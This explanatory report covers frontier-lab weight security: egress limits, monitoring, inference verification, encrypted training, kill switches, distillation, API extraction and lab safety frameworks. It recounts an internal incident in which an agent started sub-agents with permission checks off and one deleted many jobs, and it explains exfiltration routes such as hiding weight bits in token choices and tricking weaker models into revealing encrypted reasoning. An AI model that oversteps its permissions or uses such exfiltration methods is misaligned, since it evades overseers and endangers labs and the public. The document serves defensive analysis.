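Anthropic has made similar changes. Its clusters now block all outgoing traffic by default, and its internal services have to verify each other's identity before they communicate.

Surveillance is meant to catch attacks that get past the barriers. Anthropic collects security logs centrally, looks for unusual behaviour, and sets traps called honeypots. A honeypot might be a fake file of weights that no employee has any reason to open, so any attempt to open it is suspicious. Honeypots work against both human insiders and AI agents, but they are less effective against a researcher who copies real weights during a job that looks normal.

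Anthropic's monitoring of its own agents had large gaps. According to the blogger's summary, its monitors examined 25% of the consequential actions by common coding agents, but only 0.2% of other internal traffic in which a model used tools. In one incident, an employee whose AI use Anthropic wasn't logging gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions, the agent started other agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted a large number of other jobs. People found out because the jobs had disappeared. Anthropic thinks the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to confirm this.

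An agent with that much freedom could perhaps have copied a checkpoint, and nothing would have been missing afterwards for anyone to notice. Anthropic has since extended its monitoring to most other internal uses of agents. By January 2027, it wants to have central records of all its critical AI development and to use AI to analyse them for signs of theft or sabotage by people or models.

### Anthropic's egress bandwidth controls

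Anthropic limits the rate of egress (data leaving a network) from the environments that hold model weights. It considered this the most unusual of the more than 100 controls it added for ASL-3, and described the first version as preliminary.

Anthropic's limit, like the one in the draft SL5 standard, relies on the weights being large. Security systems can block traffic that rises unusually. Anthropic expects to lower the limits over time until even an attacker who had broken most of its other defences would find it very difficult to take the weights before someone noticed.

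Anthropic also found that it had to understand its outgoing traffic before it could limit it. This work improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks, apart from any protection the limits provided. The company thought it might eventually have to keep weights on air-gapped networks, and saw the limits as a step toward that.

Two terabytes is 16 trillion bits. Dividing by the speed of the connection gives the time it takes to copy them:

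| Outgoing limit | 2 TB of weights | Compressed to 0.5 TB |
|---|---|---|
| 100 Gbit/s | 160 seconds | 40 seconds |
| 1 Gbit/s | 4.4 hours | 1.1 hours |
| 100 Mbit/s | 1.9 days | 11 hours |
| 10 Mbit/s | 18.5 days | 4.6 days |

Without a limit on outbound bandwidth, a thief could copy the weights before anyone read the first alert. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting suspicious activity by a model. Its staff are then expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false. In that hour, a thief with a 100 Gbit/s connection could copy the weights 22 times. At 10 Mbit/s, they would get 4.5 gigabytes, or about 0.2% of the weights.

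As the right-hand column shows, the calculation can be too optimistic, because storing each weight in four bits instead of 16 shrinks the file to a quarter of its size. This usually makes the model somewhat worse, but a thief may accept that.

A cluster may also have many gateways. If 20 gateways each allow 10 Mbit/s, a thief who can use all of them can send out the compressed file at 200 Mbit/s, which takes only 5.6 hours. The lab therefore has to limit the total outbound traffic, including traffic to storage, suppliers and other offices. A network limit doesn't stop someone who can copy the file to a portable drive and carry it out.

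A lab can limit outgoing data much more strictly on a training cluster than on the servers that run its products, because the cluster has no customers and most of its outside traffic is incoming. The limit is hardest to set for a popular product. Suppose its servers send customers a million tokens per second, at about four bytes each. That comes to 32 Mbit/s, so a limit of 10 Mbit/s would cut off most of the customers, but a connection fast enough to serve them all could also carry the compressed weights out in about 35 hours. The strict limit on the training cluster doesn't remove this risk, because the finished model still has to move to the servers with the looser limit.

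None of these descriptions gives Anthropic's actual limits. The company listed the egress controls again in both of its 2026 Risk Reports. In the August report, according to the blogger, it withheld caveats on six of its ten main weight-security controls without saying which six. Anthropic has good reason to hide weak points from attackers, but as a result nobody outside the company can tell whether stealing the weights would take hours or weeks.

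### Weights hidden in ordinary answers

A compromised server could hide the model's weights in its answers to customers. Where two words are equally likely to come next, the server could pick the first to send a 0 and the second to send a 1. The answers would still read normally, whereas a thief who replaced them with pieces of the weight file would soon get caught. At one hidden bit per token and a million tokens per second, sending out the compressed weights would take 46 days.

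*Inference verification* is a defence against this. A separate, trusted computer repeats some of the calculations with the same random choices and checks whether the model would have produced the same tokens. Different chips round numbers slightly differently, so the computer has to tolerate small discrepancies, and the thief can hide a little data in them. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes such a scheme and uses it to put an upper bound on how much a server can leak. If verification reduced the leak to a hundredth of a bit per token, the theft would take more than 12 years instead of 46 days. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) is a more recent paper from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers.

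Anthropic has built a prototype that runs on its production systems and checks that outputs come from a particular set of weights. While building it, the company began signing all its internal token traffic, which caught one rare and harmless error. It hasn't reported how much a thief could still leak. Verification covers only the model's outputs, so a training cluster's other traffic still needs limits. It also requires the trusted computer to have its own copy of the weights.

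### Encrypting the training itself

The controls described so far leave the weights unencrypted in the cluster's memory. Training inside trusted execution environments (TEEs) would keep them encrypted there. Each server would have to pass an attestation check to get the key to the latest checkpoint. The servers would encrypt everything they exchanged and encrypt each new checkpoint before saving it.

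A finished model may fit in one protected rack, but a training run on 10,000 GPUs would take 139 racks of 72 GPUs each. The lab would have to encrypt the traffic between racks without making the GPUs wait. OpenAI's infrastructure security engineers work on "line-speed encryption", which keeps up with the network.

The lab would also have to approve new code every day. It could let a small, stable program in the TEE run any signed code, as Anthropic planned for its inference loader, but attackers would then mainly target the signing process. Researchers would lose some debugging tools too, since NVIDIA's GPUs disable performance counters in confidential mode.

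Some of the hardware for this exists, but the complete system is still an open question for Anthropic. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI claims in these documents to train frontier models this way.

A simpler alternative is to train on an ordinary isolated cluster, encrypt the final weights, test that they can be decrypted, and then erase all unencrypted copies, checkpoints and temporary files. Deleting a file from a solid-state drive may leave the data behind, so it is safer to encrypt the drives from the start and destroy their keys at the end.

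Labs could do all this with existing tools, but finding every copy is hard, including those on a failed drive or in a researcher's forgotten experiment. Researchers also have good reasons to keep checkpoints, which they use to investigate how a problem arose or to start the next version. Most importantly, destroying copies shortens the time the weights are exposed but doesn't protect them during the months when the cluster is training the model. A TEE would reduce the number of people and programs they are exposed to.

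### Switches that isolate or wipe a cluster

The remote kill switches that OpenAI proposed researching in 2024 could help a lab stop a theft that is already under way.

An isolating switch would physically disconnect the cluster from outside networks. Because it wouldn't depend on the servers' software, an intruder who controlled every server couldn't override it. A wiping switch could destroy the keys that decrypt the stored weights, which is much faster than overwriting petabytes of checkpoints. The weights in the accelerators' memory would have to be erased separately, for example by cutting the power.

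Either switch would attract saboteurs. At an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, a false alarm that idled 100,000 GPUs for a day would waste $4.8 million, and a wipe without a good backup could destroy the model. The lab would therefore want two people to authorise the use of either switch, but finding the second person takes time. Isolation seems the better first response because the lab can reverse it, though neither switch can recover a copy of the weights that has already left the cluster.

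The public record doesn't show that labs have built such switches. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI paused the use of frontier models on its research clusters in any run that could execute code or use tools to reach the Internet. It then decided which types of work could safely resume. This shows that a lab can stop a large part of its research, but OpenAI's pause came days after the attack.

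### Lost research time

The response to that breach is also some of the best evidence of how much security can burden research. OpenAI wrote that meeting its new standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". For two weeks, it stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that its large frontier run restarted only on 28 August, and that some smaller experiments were still on hold in September. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the release of Astra had been delayed by "a certain number of weeks".

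Much of this came from a hurried, one-time move of work to safer environments. Monitoring, however, uses computing power continuously. OpenAI estimates that it takes about 20% as much as the inference being monitored, so the company needs roughly 200 more GPUs for every 1,000 running monitored models.

Anthropic mainly gave up staff time. Starting in April 2026, it reassigned about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, moved some researchers to security and safeguards, and paused most new product features. By early summer, most teams had met the conditions for returning to their old work.

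Both companies were trying to contain their own models as well as stop thieves, so these figures overstate the burden of protecting weights alone. They may understate the burden of stronger protection, because neither company moved its research to a fully isolated network. Ordinary measures seem to impose only a modest burden. Anthropic said in 2025 that its signed commits and extra reviews didn't significantly slow its engineers, though this is the company's own judgement.

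In May 2026, Anthropic was sceptical that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. It then built prototype environments and ran real workloads in them to find out how much isolation would reduce productivity. It reported on 19 October that this work was broadly complete, but gave no productivity figure and said it hadn't concentrated on matching physical security. Anthropic plans to put inference systems in isolated environments in the near future. It hasn't announced a date for doing the same with training, although it thinks AI could plausibly automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027.

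## What can be taken without copying the weights?

A lab can lose much of what makes its weights valuable even if nobody copies them. Competitors can train on the model answers it sells, and researchers who know how it built the model can change jobs. Other companies also publish the weights of models that may be only slightly less capable. This raises the objection that labs shouldn't spend so much on protecting weights if rivals can get similar abilities another way.

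### Recovering one layer through the public interface

Customers' software sends text to a model through an application programming interface (API) and receives an answer. In principle, an attacker can work out the weights from the answers. With OpenAI's permission, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues did this for one layer of models the company was then selling (*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, 2024).

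Before a language model chooses a token, it computes a list of numbers called its hidden state. The last layer multiplies this list by a matrix of weights to give every token in the vocabulary a score. The hidden state is much shorter than the vocabulary. In the largest version of Meta's LLaMA, it has 8,192 numbers for a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. The scores therefore follow a pattern that reveals something about the matrix.

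Suppose the hidden state has two numbers and the vocabulary has three tokens, with weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). A hidden state of (3, 1) gives the scores 3, 1 and 4, and a hidden state of (2, 5) gives 2, 5 and 7. The third score is always the sum of the first two. Someone who sees only the scores can work out that the hidden state has two numbers and that the third token's weights are the sum of the other two tokens' weights. They can't find the exact weights, because doubling all the weights and halving the hidden state would produce the same scores.

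OpenAI's API didn't show all the scores. It gave the log probabilities of the five likeliest tokens, and it let customers add a bias to the scores of tokens they chose. The researchers used a large bias to push four tokens at a time into the top five beside a reference token, then subtracted the bias again:

token's score − reference score = token's log probability − reference log probability − bias

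At four tokens per query, a vocabulary of 100,000 takes 25,000 queries for a single prompt, and the attack needs more prompts than there are numbers in the hidden state. It was still cheap for small models:

| OpenAI model | Numbers in hidden state | Cost of finding that number | Cost of recovering the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
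| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. One defence the researchers suggested is to block requests that both use a bias and return log probabilities, which makes the attack about ten times as expensive. Removing the bias feature would be safer, but some customers use it to control what the model writes.

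Recovering the last layer is far from stealing the whole model. In LLaMA's largest version, for example, that layer has about 262 million of the 65 billion weights, or 0.4%. Carlini and colleagues saw "no obvious methodology" for reaching the layers beneath it, because the operations between layers destroy the simple pattern. They also saw no immediate practical use for the layer they recovered. A competitor who wants the model's abilities doesn't need its exact weights.

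### Learning from the answers

In distillation, a developer sends many questions to one model, called the teacher, and trains another, the student, to produce similar answers. Labs do this to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an industry body, distinguishes this authorised use from adversarial distillation, which often breaks the teacher's terms of use.

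The student model has its own weights and may have a different architecture. How much it learns depends partly on how many answers its developer collects and how much computing power the developer has for training.

None of the protections for weight files prevents distillation. Even a trusted execution environment (TEE) that hides the weights perfectly has to release the model's answers. Limits on outgoing data don't help much, because the answers are small compared with the weights and leave as ordinary customer traffic. At four bytes per token, five billion tokens come to 20 gigabytes, a hundredth of the size of a trillion-weight model. They would cost $125,000 at an assumed price of $25 per million tokens.

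Labs usually hide their models' most valuable outputs. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, including abandoned approaches and corrected mistakes. A student model can learn more from these steps than from the answer alone, so labs typically show customers only a summary of them.

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November 2026, describes a test of how much the hidden steps help a student model. OpenAI trained copies of the same student model, some on the teacher's exact reasoning and others on what a customer would normally see. The students trained on the exact reasoning generally did better on cybersecurity tests after the initial training. After further training, they were ahead only at the highest computing budget tested, and the other students did better at lower budgets, as OKDiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento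 interno de sus modelos* reports. OpenAI concludes that protecting the reasoning can limit the transfer of dangerous skills. The mixed result also suggests that a competitor can learn a good deal from the visible answers, which the lab can't hide from its customers.

### Accusations against Chinese companies

In early 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic accused Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling their models on a large scale, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). A White House memo made a similar accusation in April. China's embassy called it "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial scale campaigns*.

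Anthropic published a more detailed account in September, covering seven campaigns that it attributed to labs in China. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports Anthropic's claim that Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude through 5,380 fraudulent accounts in one ten-day period. That is fewer than six requests per account per day, so a lab that looked at each account separately might not have noticed anything unusual.

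OpenAI described a campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning. On 24 and 25 July, it logged 16,000 extraction requests from more than 4,000 users. It linked the core of the activity to people associated with Moonshot but didn't know whether a single group was behind all of it. It said the attempts were "not necessarily successful".

On 8 September, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued a joint warning about DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies said these companies had extracted billions of tokens through millions of requests to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies consider distillation a core part of the companies' development strategies.

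Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) summarises the agencies' claims about what individual companies took. DeepSeek used outputs from American models to help train V3 and R1, so the agencies argue that its reported training cost of $5.6 million omits the true cost of this data. Moonshot focused on software engineering and mathematics. By mid-2026, Z.AI had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to improve its models' reasoning.

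Moonshot denied in July that it had made its Kimi K3 model by distillation. In late October, The Information reported that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied heavily on GPT-6 Astra's outputs for their newest models. Neither company immediately replied to Reuters about the report, according to The Indian Express' *DeepSeek, Moonshot used OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra to train latest models*. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has defended distillation in general as an important principle of open-source development.

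Outsiders can't check the labs' account records, and the labs compete with the companies they accuse. One independent test partly supports the accusations. Researchers from the University of Tübingen, the Max Planck Institute, MATS and the security company Snyk gave open models the first few words of closed models' hidden reasoning on 90 questions. For some prompts, Kimi K3's continuations were strikingly similar to the reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol. A DeepSeek model and one from the US company Thinking Machines did not resemble Claude in this way. The researchers cautioned that their work "cannot causally establish distillation", according to The Indian Express's *Can an AI model’s ‘reasoning’ be extracted?*. Large-scale distillation probably took place, but nobody has shown publicly how much of these models' ability came from it.

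### Encrypted reasoning that the wrong model could open

Providers send hidden reasoning to the customer's software as an encrypted block, and the software returns it with the next request so the provider doesn't have to store it. The customer can't read the block, but the provider's systems decrypt it for the model.

In August 2026, the same group of researchers showed that a company's weaker model would reveal the encrypted reasoning of its stronger one. The attack worked on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and all three companies then blocked it. The security company Xint found that OpenAI's fix did not cover a feature that condenses long conversations. Xint used that feature to pass reasoning from GPT-5.6 Sol to two older models, which revealed it. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 23 October and paid Xint $6,000, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Exposed AI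 Reasoning to Researchers*. Xint did not report training a model on the reasoning it recovered.

The mistake is similar to letting a key management service (KMS) release a key to any program in a genuine TEE. In both cases, nobody has to break the encryption, because the system decrypts secrets for software that shouldn't have them. Preventing this takes the same kind of specialist who protects weight files.

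OpenAI has since reported large improvements. In its own automated tests, attacks on reasoning from an earlier request succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. The success rate for attacks on reasoning from the current request fell from 22.9% to 0.9%, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*.

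Anthropic announced in October that distillers were getting between a tenth and a hundredth as many reasoning tokens as before. It had banned tens of thousands of accounts, and said its filters blocked fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests. Since 24 September, Anthropic has charged customers for some blocked requests, including legitimate ones. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* notes that the results come from internal evaluations, and that Anthropic doesn't know how long the defences will last.

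The three agencies also recommend watching for groups of accounts that act together, run day and night or use up a new subscription unusually fast. If a provider suspects distillation, it can vary its answers or switch the customer to a weaker model without telling them. This spoils the training data, but a customer wrongly suspected would also pay for worse answers without knowing why.

### Ideas are harder to contain than files

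A competitor can also learn how the lab built its model. RAND's July 2026 study calls this know-how "algorithmic insights," meaning techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper. For language models evaluated between 2012 and 2023, such advances halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a training run that cost $78 million, the estimate RAND cited for GPT-4, would cost less than $10 million two years later, even if chips didn't improve.

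A lab can keep its weights on a few guarded servers, but an idea may exist in source code, meeting notes, chat messages and the memories of everyone who worked on it. Someone can pass it on in a few lines of code or a short conversation, or read it off a colleague's screen. Limits on outgoing data, which can delay the theft of weights by weeks, don't stop something this small.

RAND lists 44 attack vectors in nine categories. The experts it consulted considered it highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs, to use human spies or exploit weaknesses in staff and procedures. Encryption cannot prevent an employee from accidentally giving away a secret at a conference.

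RAND's five insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5) match the attacker classes in its 2024 study of weight security. ISL1 and ISL2 mostly involve good ordinary security and sharing information only with people who need it. ISL3 adds formal information classification, an insider-threat programme, separated networks and checks on suppliers. At ISL4 and ISL5, a lab may need isolated buildings shielded against stray signals, government-standard vetting, and restrictions on travel, remote work and outside communication. Some of this may be impossible without government help.

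The main principle at every level is compartmentalisation, dividing up knowledge so that few people have all of it. This is likely to hurt research more than protecting weights does, because researchers make progress by discussing each other's work. A lab might reasonably choose strong protection for its weights and only ISL2 for its ideas.

According to RAND, a lab that wants to protect its insights first has to protect its weights to a suitable level, partly because the weights can reveal some of the methods behind them. Someone who steals only the methods still needs the data, accelerators and time to train a model.

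### How far behind are open-weight models?

The objection is most persuasive where anyone can download a model that does nearly the same thing. Moonshot acknowledges that Kimi K3, its most powerful open-weight model, still trails the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI. But it says K3 beats Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at rebuilding software projects from scratch, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. This is the developer's own claim, but it shows why a single figure for the lag in months can mislead, because an open model may match the frontier at one task and be far behind at another.

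The gap between protecting a model's weights and protecting its abilities matters for safety in areas such as cybersecurity. The US Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence rated Z.AI's GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model to date, able to build complete exploits. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports Anthropic's claim that Z.AI developed it partly by extracting cyber abilities from American models. If so, protecting those American models' weights did not stop their cyber abilities from spreading.

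Distillation can also work quickly. OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September 2026, and on 17 October, about six weeks later, DeepSeek launched one of the models reportedly distilled from it. That doesn't mean DeepSeek's model is as good as Astra. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that distillation helps China to remain "an even faster follower", which implies that China is still behind.

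The gap is also smaller than it might have been, partly because distillation has been easy. If the new defences hold, open models may fall further behind, and a stolen copy of a closed model would be worth more. Because the gap may change, its current size isn't enough to support the objection.

### What a stolen copy adds

Someone with a copy of the weights gets everything the model can do, including abilities they never thought to ask about, and can start using it as soon as they have enough accelerators. A distiller first has to collect the model's answers and train a student model on them, and gets only what the student learns from those answers.

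The lab also has more chances to stop distillation. A distillation campaign may need millions of requests over many months, and during that time the lab can close accounts or degrade the answers. Neither measure works against someone who already has a stolen copy of the weights.

A stolen copy is also free of the provider's safeguards, but so are the alternatives. A student model doesn't automatically learn its teacher's refusals, and users can remove those of an open-weight model. CBS News searched Hugging Face for "abliterated", a term for models with their refusals removed, and found more than 8,000 models. Unlike the alternatives, a stolen copy has the full ability of a frontier model. A thief can also retrain it for a particular purpose, which an ordinary API may not allow.

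How long weight security delays attackers depends on when others reach the same ability. Suppose a lab finishes a model in January that can find serious software flaws, and an equally capable open-weight model appears in September. A theft in February gives attackers the ability seven months early, and a theft in August only one month early. After September, a stolen copy adds little to that particular danger. Defenders can use the months before September to find and fix flaws, so even a short delay may be valuable in cybersecurity.

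A model that helps people make biological weapons could do much more harm, and there may be no quick fix, so a few months' delay could justify a large expense. Weight security matters most here against groups that could run a stolen model but couldn't train or distil one themselves. But it can't stop them from getting the ability once someone publishes an open model that has it.

Weight security does much less to protect a lab's commercial lead over a large company with its own researchers and accelerators. That company can study published research, hire people and distil the models the lab sells, and may prefer these methods to a risky break-in.

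Outsiders can't distil a model the lab hasn't released, because they can't query it, and there may be no open model close to it. If labs keep their best systems for internal research, as the draft SL5 standard anticipates, stealing the weights may be the only quick way for an outsider to get those systems' full abilities.

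## How does weight security fit into the labs' safety frameworks and the law?

A lab can monitor its customers, release a model in stages and train it to refuse dangerous requests, but whoever runs a stolen copy escapes all of these safeguards. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) gives this reason for protecting weights.

A safety framework is a lab's published policy on which abilities it considers dangerous and what it will do when a model gains them. Anthropic describes the principle as "if-then", meaning that if a model passes a certain capability level, the lab adds stricter safeguards, including some against weight theft. OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, also called for security against exfiltration for any model whose risk was rated high or critical before safeguards were applied.

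The table compares that framework's successor, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), with Google DeepMind's framework and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). SL2 to SL4 are RAND's security levels.

| Lab | What the model can do | Security the lab promises or recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons | ASL-3 or better, the protections it adopted in 2025 |
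| Anthropic | Replace the scarce experts needed to develop new ones | ASL-3 or better; roughly SL4 recommended for the whole industry |
| Anthropic | Replace all its researchers, or double the pace of AI progress | Ambitious security research and full logging; roughly SL4 recommended for the whole industry |
| OpenAI | Reach "High" in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement | A list of controls, with no RAND level |
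| OpenAI | Reach "Critical" in any of these | Not specified; development halts until it is |
| Google DeepMind | Add to severe harm from weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation | SL2 with additions ("SL2+") |
| Google DeepMind | Substantially accelerate AI development | SL3 |
| Google DeepMind | Fully automate the work of any AI research team at Google | SL4, if the whole field adopts it |

### Anthropic's ASL-3 commitment and what replaced it

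Anthropic first applied its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4. The relevant threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the model did clearly better than its predecessor on related tests, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. Anthropic hadn't established that the model crossed the threshold but couldn't rule it out, so it adopted the protections as a precaution and kept the option of removing them if they proved unnecessary.

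The security half of ASL-3 is meant to protect the weights against most attackers, especially those who don't work for a state. Anthropic narrowed the standard about a week before it released the model. The earlier text explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the attackers it covered. The version that took effect on 14 May 2025 excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. Anthropic (2026) calls this a minor revision in its changelog.

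The exclusion was large in practice because it covered everyone who could request access to systems that process weights. The company may have been correcting a standard that was too ambitious for a first attempt. But it made the change just as it needed to declare that it had met the standard, so an outsider can't tell how much the deadline influenced the decision.

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic publicly committed "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that kept the risk acceptable. In February 2026, it rewrote the policy to separate what it would do itself from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic now promises to maintain or improve ASL-3. SL4 is one of the industry recommendations, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following alone.

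Anthropic argues that the total risk depends on every developer. If one lab stopped to build better defences while the others carried on, the labs with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development, and the lab that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this hasn't happened yet but thinks it is likely enough to prepare for.

For weight security, the argument is strongest when several labs have equally capable models, because a thief can choose the easiest target. It is much weaker for a lab that is clearly ahead, because the thief can't get an equivalent model elsewhere. The argument also gives every lab a reason to wait for the others. Anthropic tries to address this with commitments that apply when it is confident that the relevant competitors are doing the same.

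A shortfall against SL4 therefore doesn't, by itself, oblige Anthropic to stop. The company has to describe the risks in regular Risk Reports and explain why it believes the benefits justify them. It also publishes security goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap and grades its own progress, but the goals aren't hard commitments. Anthropic had published an earlier non-binding list in October 2024, of controls it intended to adopt for ASL-3. One was research tools that don't give direct access to weights, which it was still preparing to test in 2026.

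Anthropic's recommendations for models that can automate AI research cover the insiders it excluded from ASL-3. Anthropic thinks a lab with such a model should be able to argue that even a malicious employee with the greatest possible access couldn't use it to cause a catastrophe. The controls would have to apply to the most privileged engineers and the chief executive. Anthropic also recommends defending these models against leading states, but exempts attackers who are themselves bound by a credible safety regime, so labs under such a regime wouldn't have to guard against theft by one another.

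Anthropic decides whether a model has reached a threshold. For highly capable models, it promises that at least one outside party with relevant expertise and no stake in the result will review its Risk Report. Since April 2026, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's board, has been able to request such reviews and approve the reviewers. Anthropic promises more outside review than the other two labs, but it still proposes the reviewers.

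### OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds

OpenAI focuses on "severe harm", which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A High capability makes an existing danger significantly worse, for example by helping a novice create a known biological or chemical threat. A Critical capability creates a new kind of danger, for example by allowing a model to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

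OpenAI requires the security controls on its list for any model that reaches High in any of the three areas. For AI self-improvement, High means that the model would help every OpenAI researcher as much as a mid-career research engineer would, and the security controls are the only safeguard the company requires. This makes sense if the main worry is someone else getting the model. OpenAI wants its own staff to use it for AI research, so training it to refuse such work would defeat the purpose.

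OpenAI's list includes encryption, separated networks, hardware-backed security, strict limits on access, approval by several people for changes to critical infrastructure, round-the-clock monitoring, and regular audits by outside firms. OpenAI aligns these controls with standards used in many industries, such as ISO 27001 and SOC 2. It says the controls protect against internal and external adversaries but doesn't specify how capable those adversaries are. A lab could follow every item and be ready for a criminal group but not for an intelligence agency.

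One critical review, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objects that OpenAI expects ordinary layered defences to be enough for High-level threats and probably even for Critical ones. The weakness is that OpenAI's list sets no target for how many independent layers to use against each class of attacker. RAND also relies on layering, but it specifies those numbers.

OpenAI's chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decisions. A Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, but the company's leadership appoints the group's members and can act without it. A board committee can review the decisions, and the board can reverse them. Employees can also report suspected violations.

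The strictest rule in the three frameworks is OpenAI's rule for Critical models, which requires it to halt development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI hadn't specified any when it published the framework, as *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out, but it expected to update the document before any of its models reached that level.

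OpenAI can also relax its requirements if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and weaker safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and conclude that relaxing the requirements wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. Anthropic reasons similarly about competitors, but OpenAI's provision applies only after a competitor has released such a model.

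### Google DeepMind's case against higher security

Google DeepMind gives the most explicit reason for not recommending stronger security. It recommends SL2+ for models that could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, because the people who would gain most from such help are unlikely to be capable of an SL3-class theft. SL2+ is RAND's SL2 plus measures against insiders and well-resourced attackers who don't work for a state. These measures may include a dedicated insider-risk team, background checks, confined environments for untrusted inputs, and test attacks that imitate advanced hacking groups.

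This assumes that the thief and the user are the same person. A skilled group could steal the weights and sell them or post them online, as someone did with Meta's LLaMA, and people who could never have broken into Google would then have them. AI may also make the weaker groups better at breaking in, so judgements about what they can steal need regular revision.

Google DeepMind accepts that states might want to steal a model that helps with cyberattacks, but it still recommends SL2+. Defenders can use AI too and society can adapt, so stronger security probably isn't worth the harm to innovation. It recommends SL3 for a model that substantially speeds up AI research, but thinks most of the speedup will come from whole systems of models and workflows, so the weights alone would be less valuable to a thief. For a model that can fully automate AI research, it wants "exceptional security" despite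 the drawbacks, because a thief with enough computing power could quickly develop something much more dangerous.

The company adopts RAND's goals and principles at each level without committing to its specific measures. The company's short description of SL4 mentions isolating the weights and hardening data centres, but not confidential computing, which RAND includes at that level and Google DeepMind itself listed for TPUs in 2024.

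The recommendations also have broad exceptions. Google DeepMind can accept a lower security level if other companies apply that level to similar models, or if it thinks the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. If every lab used the first exception, the industry's usual practice would become the standard, however weak it was. The company believes its recommendations will have little value to society unless the whole field follows them.

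Google DeepMind's framework says little about who makes these decisions, and its governance section is one paragraph about internal reviews and escalation. A commentary titled *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes SL2+ as an improvement but calls the governance section thin and criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with limited external accountability. Google DeepMind "aims" to tell the appropriate authorities if a model reaches a critical level and poses a serious, unmitigated risk to public safety.

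### Astra and the rule to halt

The first real test of OpenAI's rule for Critical models came on 7 August 2026, when the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model still in development. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on evaluations from the previous few days. Its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had reached only High.

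OpenAI tightened the isolation of its research and the protection of Astra's weights, and paused all internal work on the model that didn't yet meet the new requirements. On 18 August, OpenAI reported that some Astra training and evaluations met the new standard but a significant number were still on hold. It was moving safety and alignment research to the secure environments first. The same day, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. It designated Astra as Critical on 1 September and began releasing it two days later.

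Whether OpenAI followed its own rule depends on how one reads it. The company could argue that it specified suitable controls in August and paused whatever fell short of them, which was the rule's purpose. It also didn't formally conclude that Astra was Critical until September. But some development continued after 7 August, and OpenAI hadn't updated the framework in advance, as it had expected to. It published its new requirements only in broad terms, so outsiders couldn't check whether they amounted to a Critical standard.

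The framework had some effect, since OpenAI delayed valuable research. But Astra's result was only part of the reason, because the breach of Hugging Face in July had already led OpenAI to pause many uses of its models. OpenAI also had to decide what the strictest requirement in its policy meant after it had a model that might trigger that requirement.

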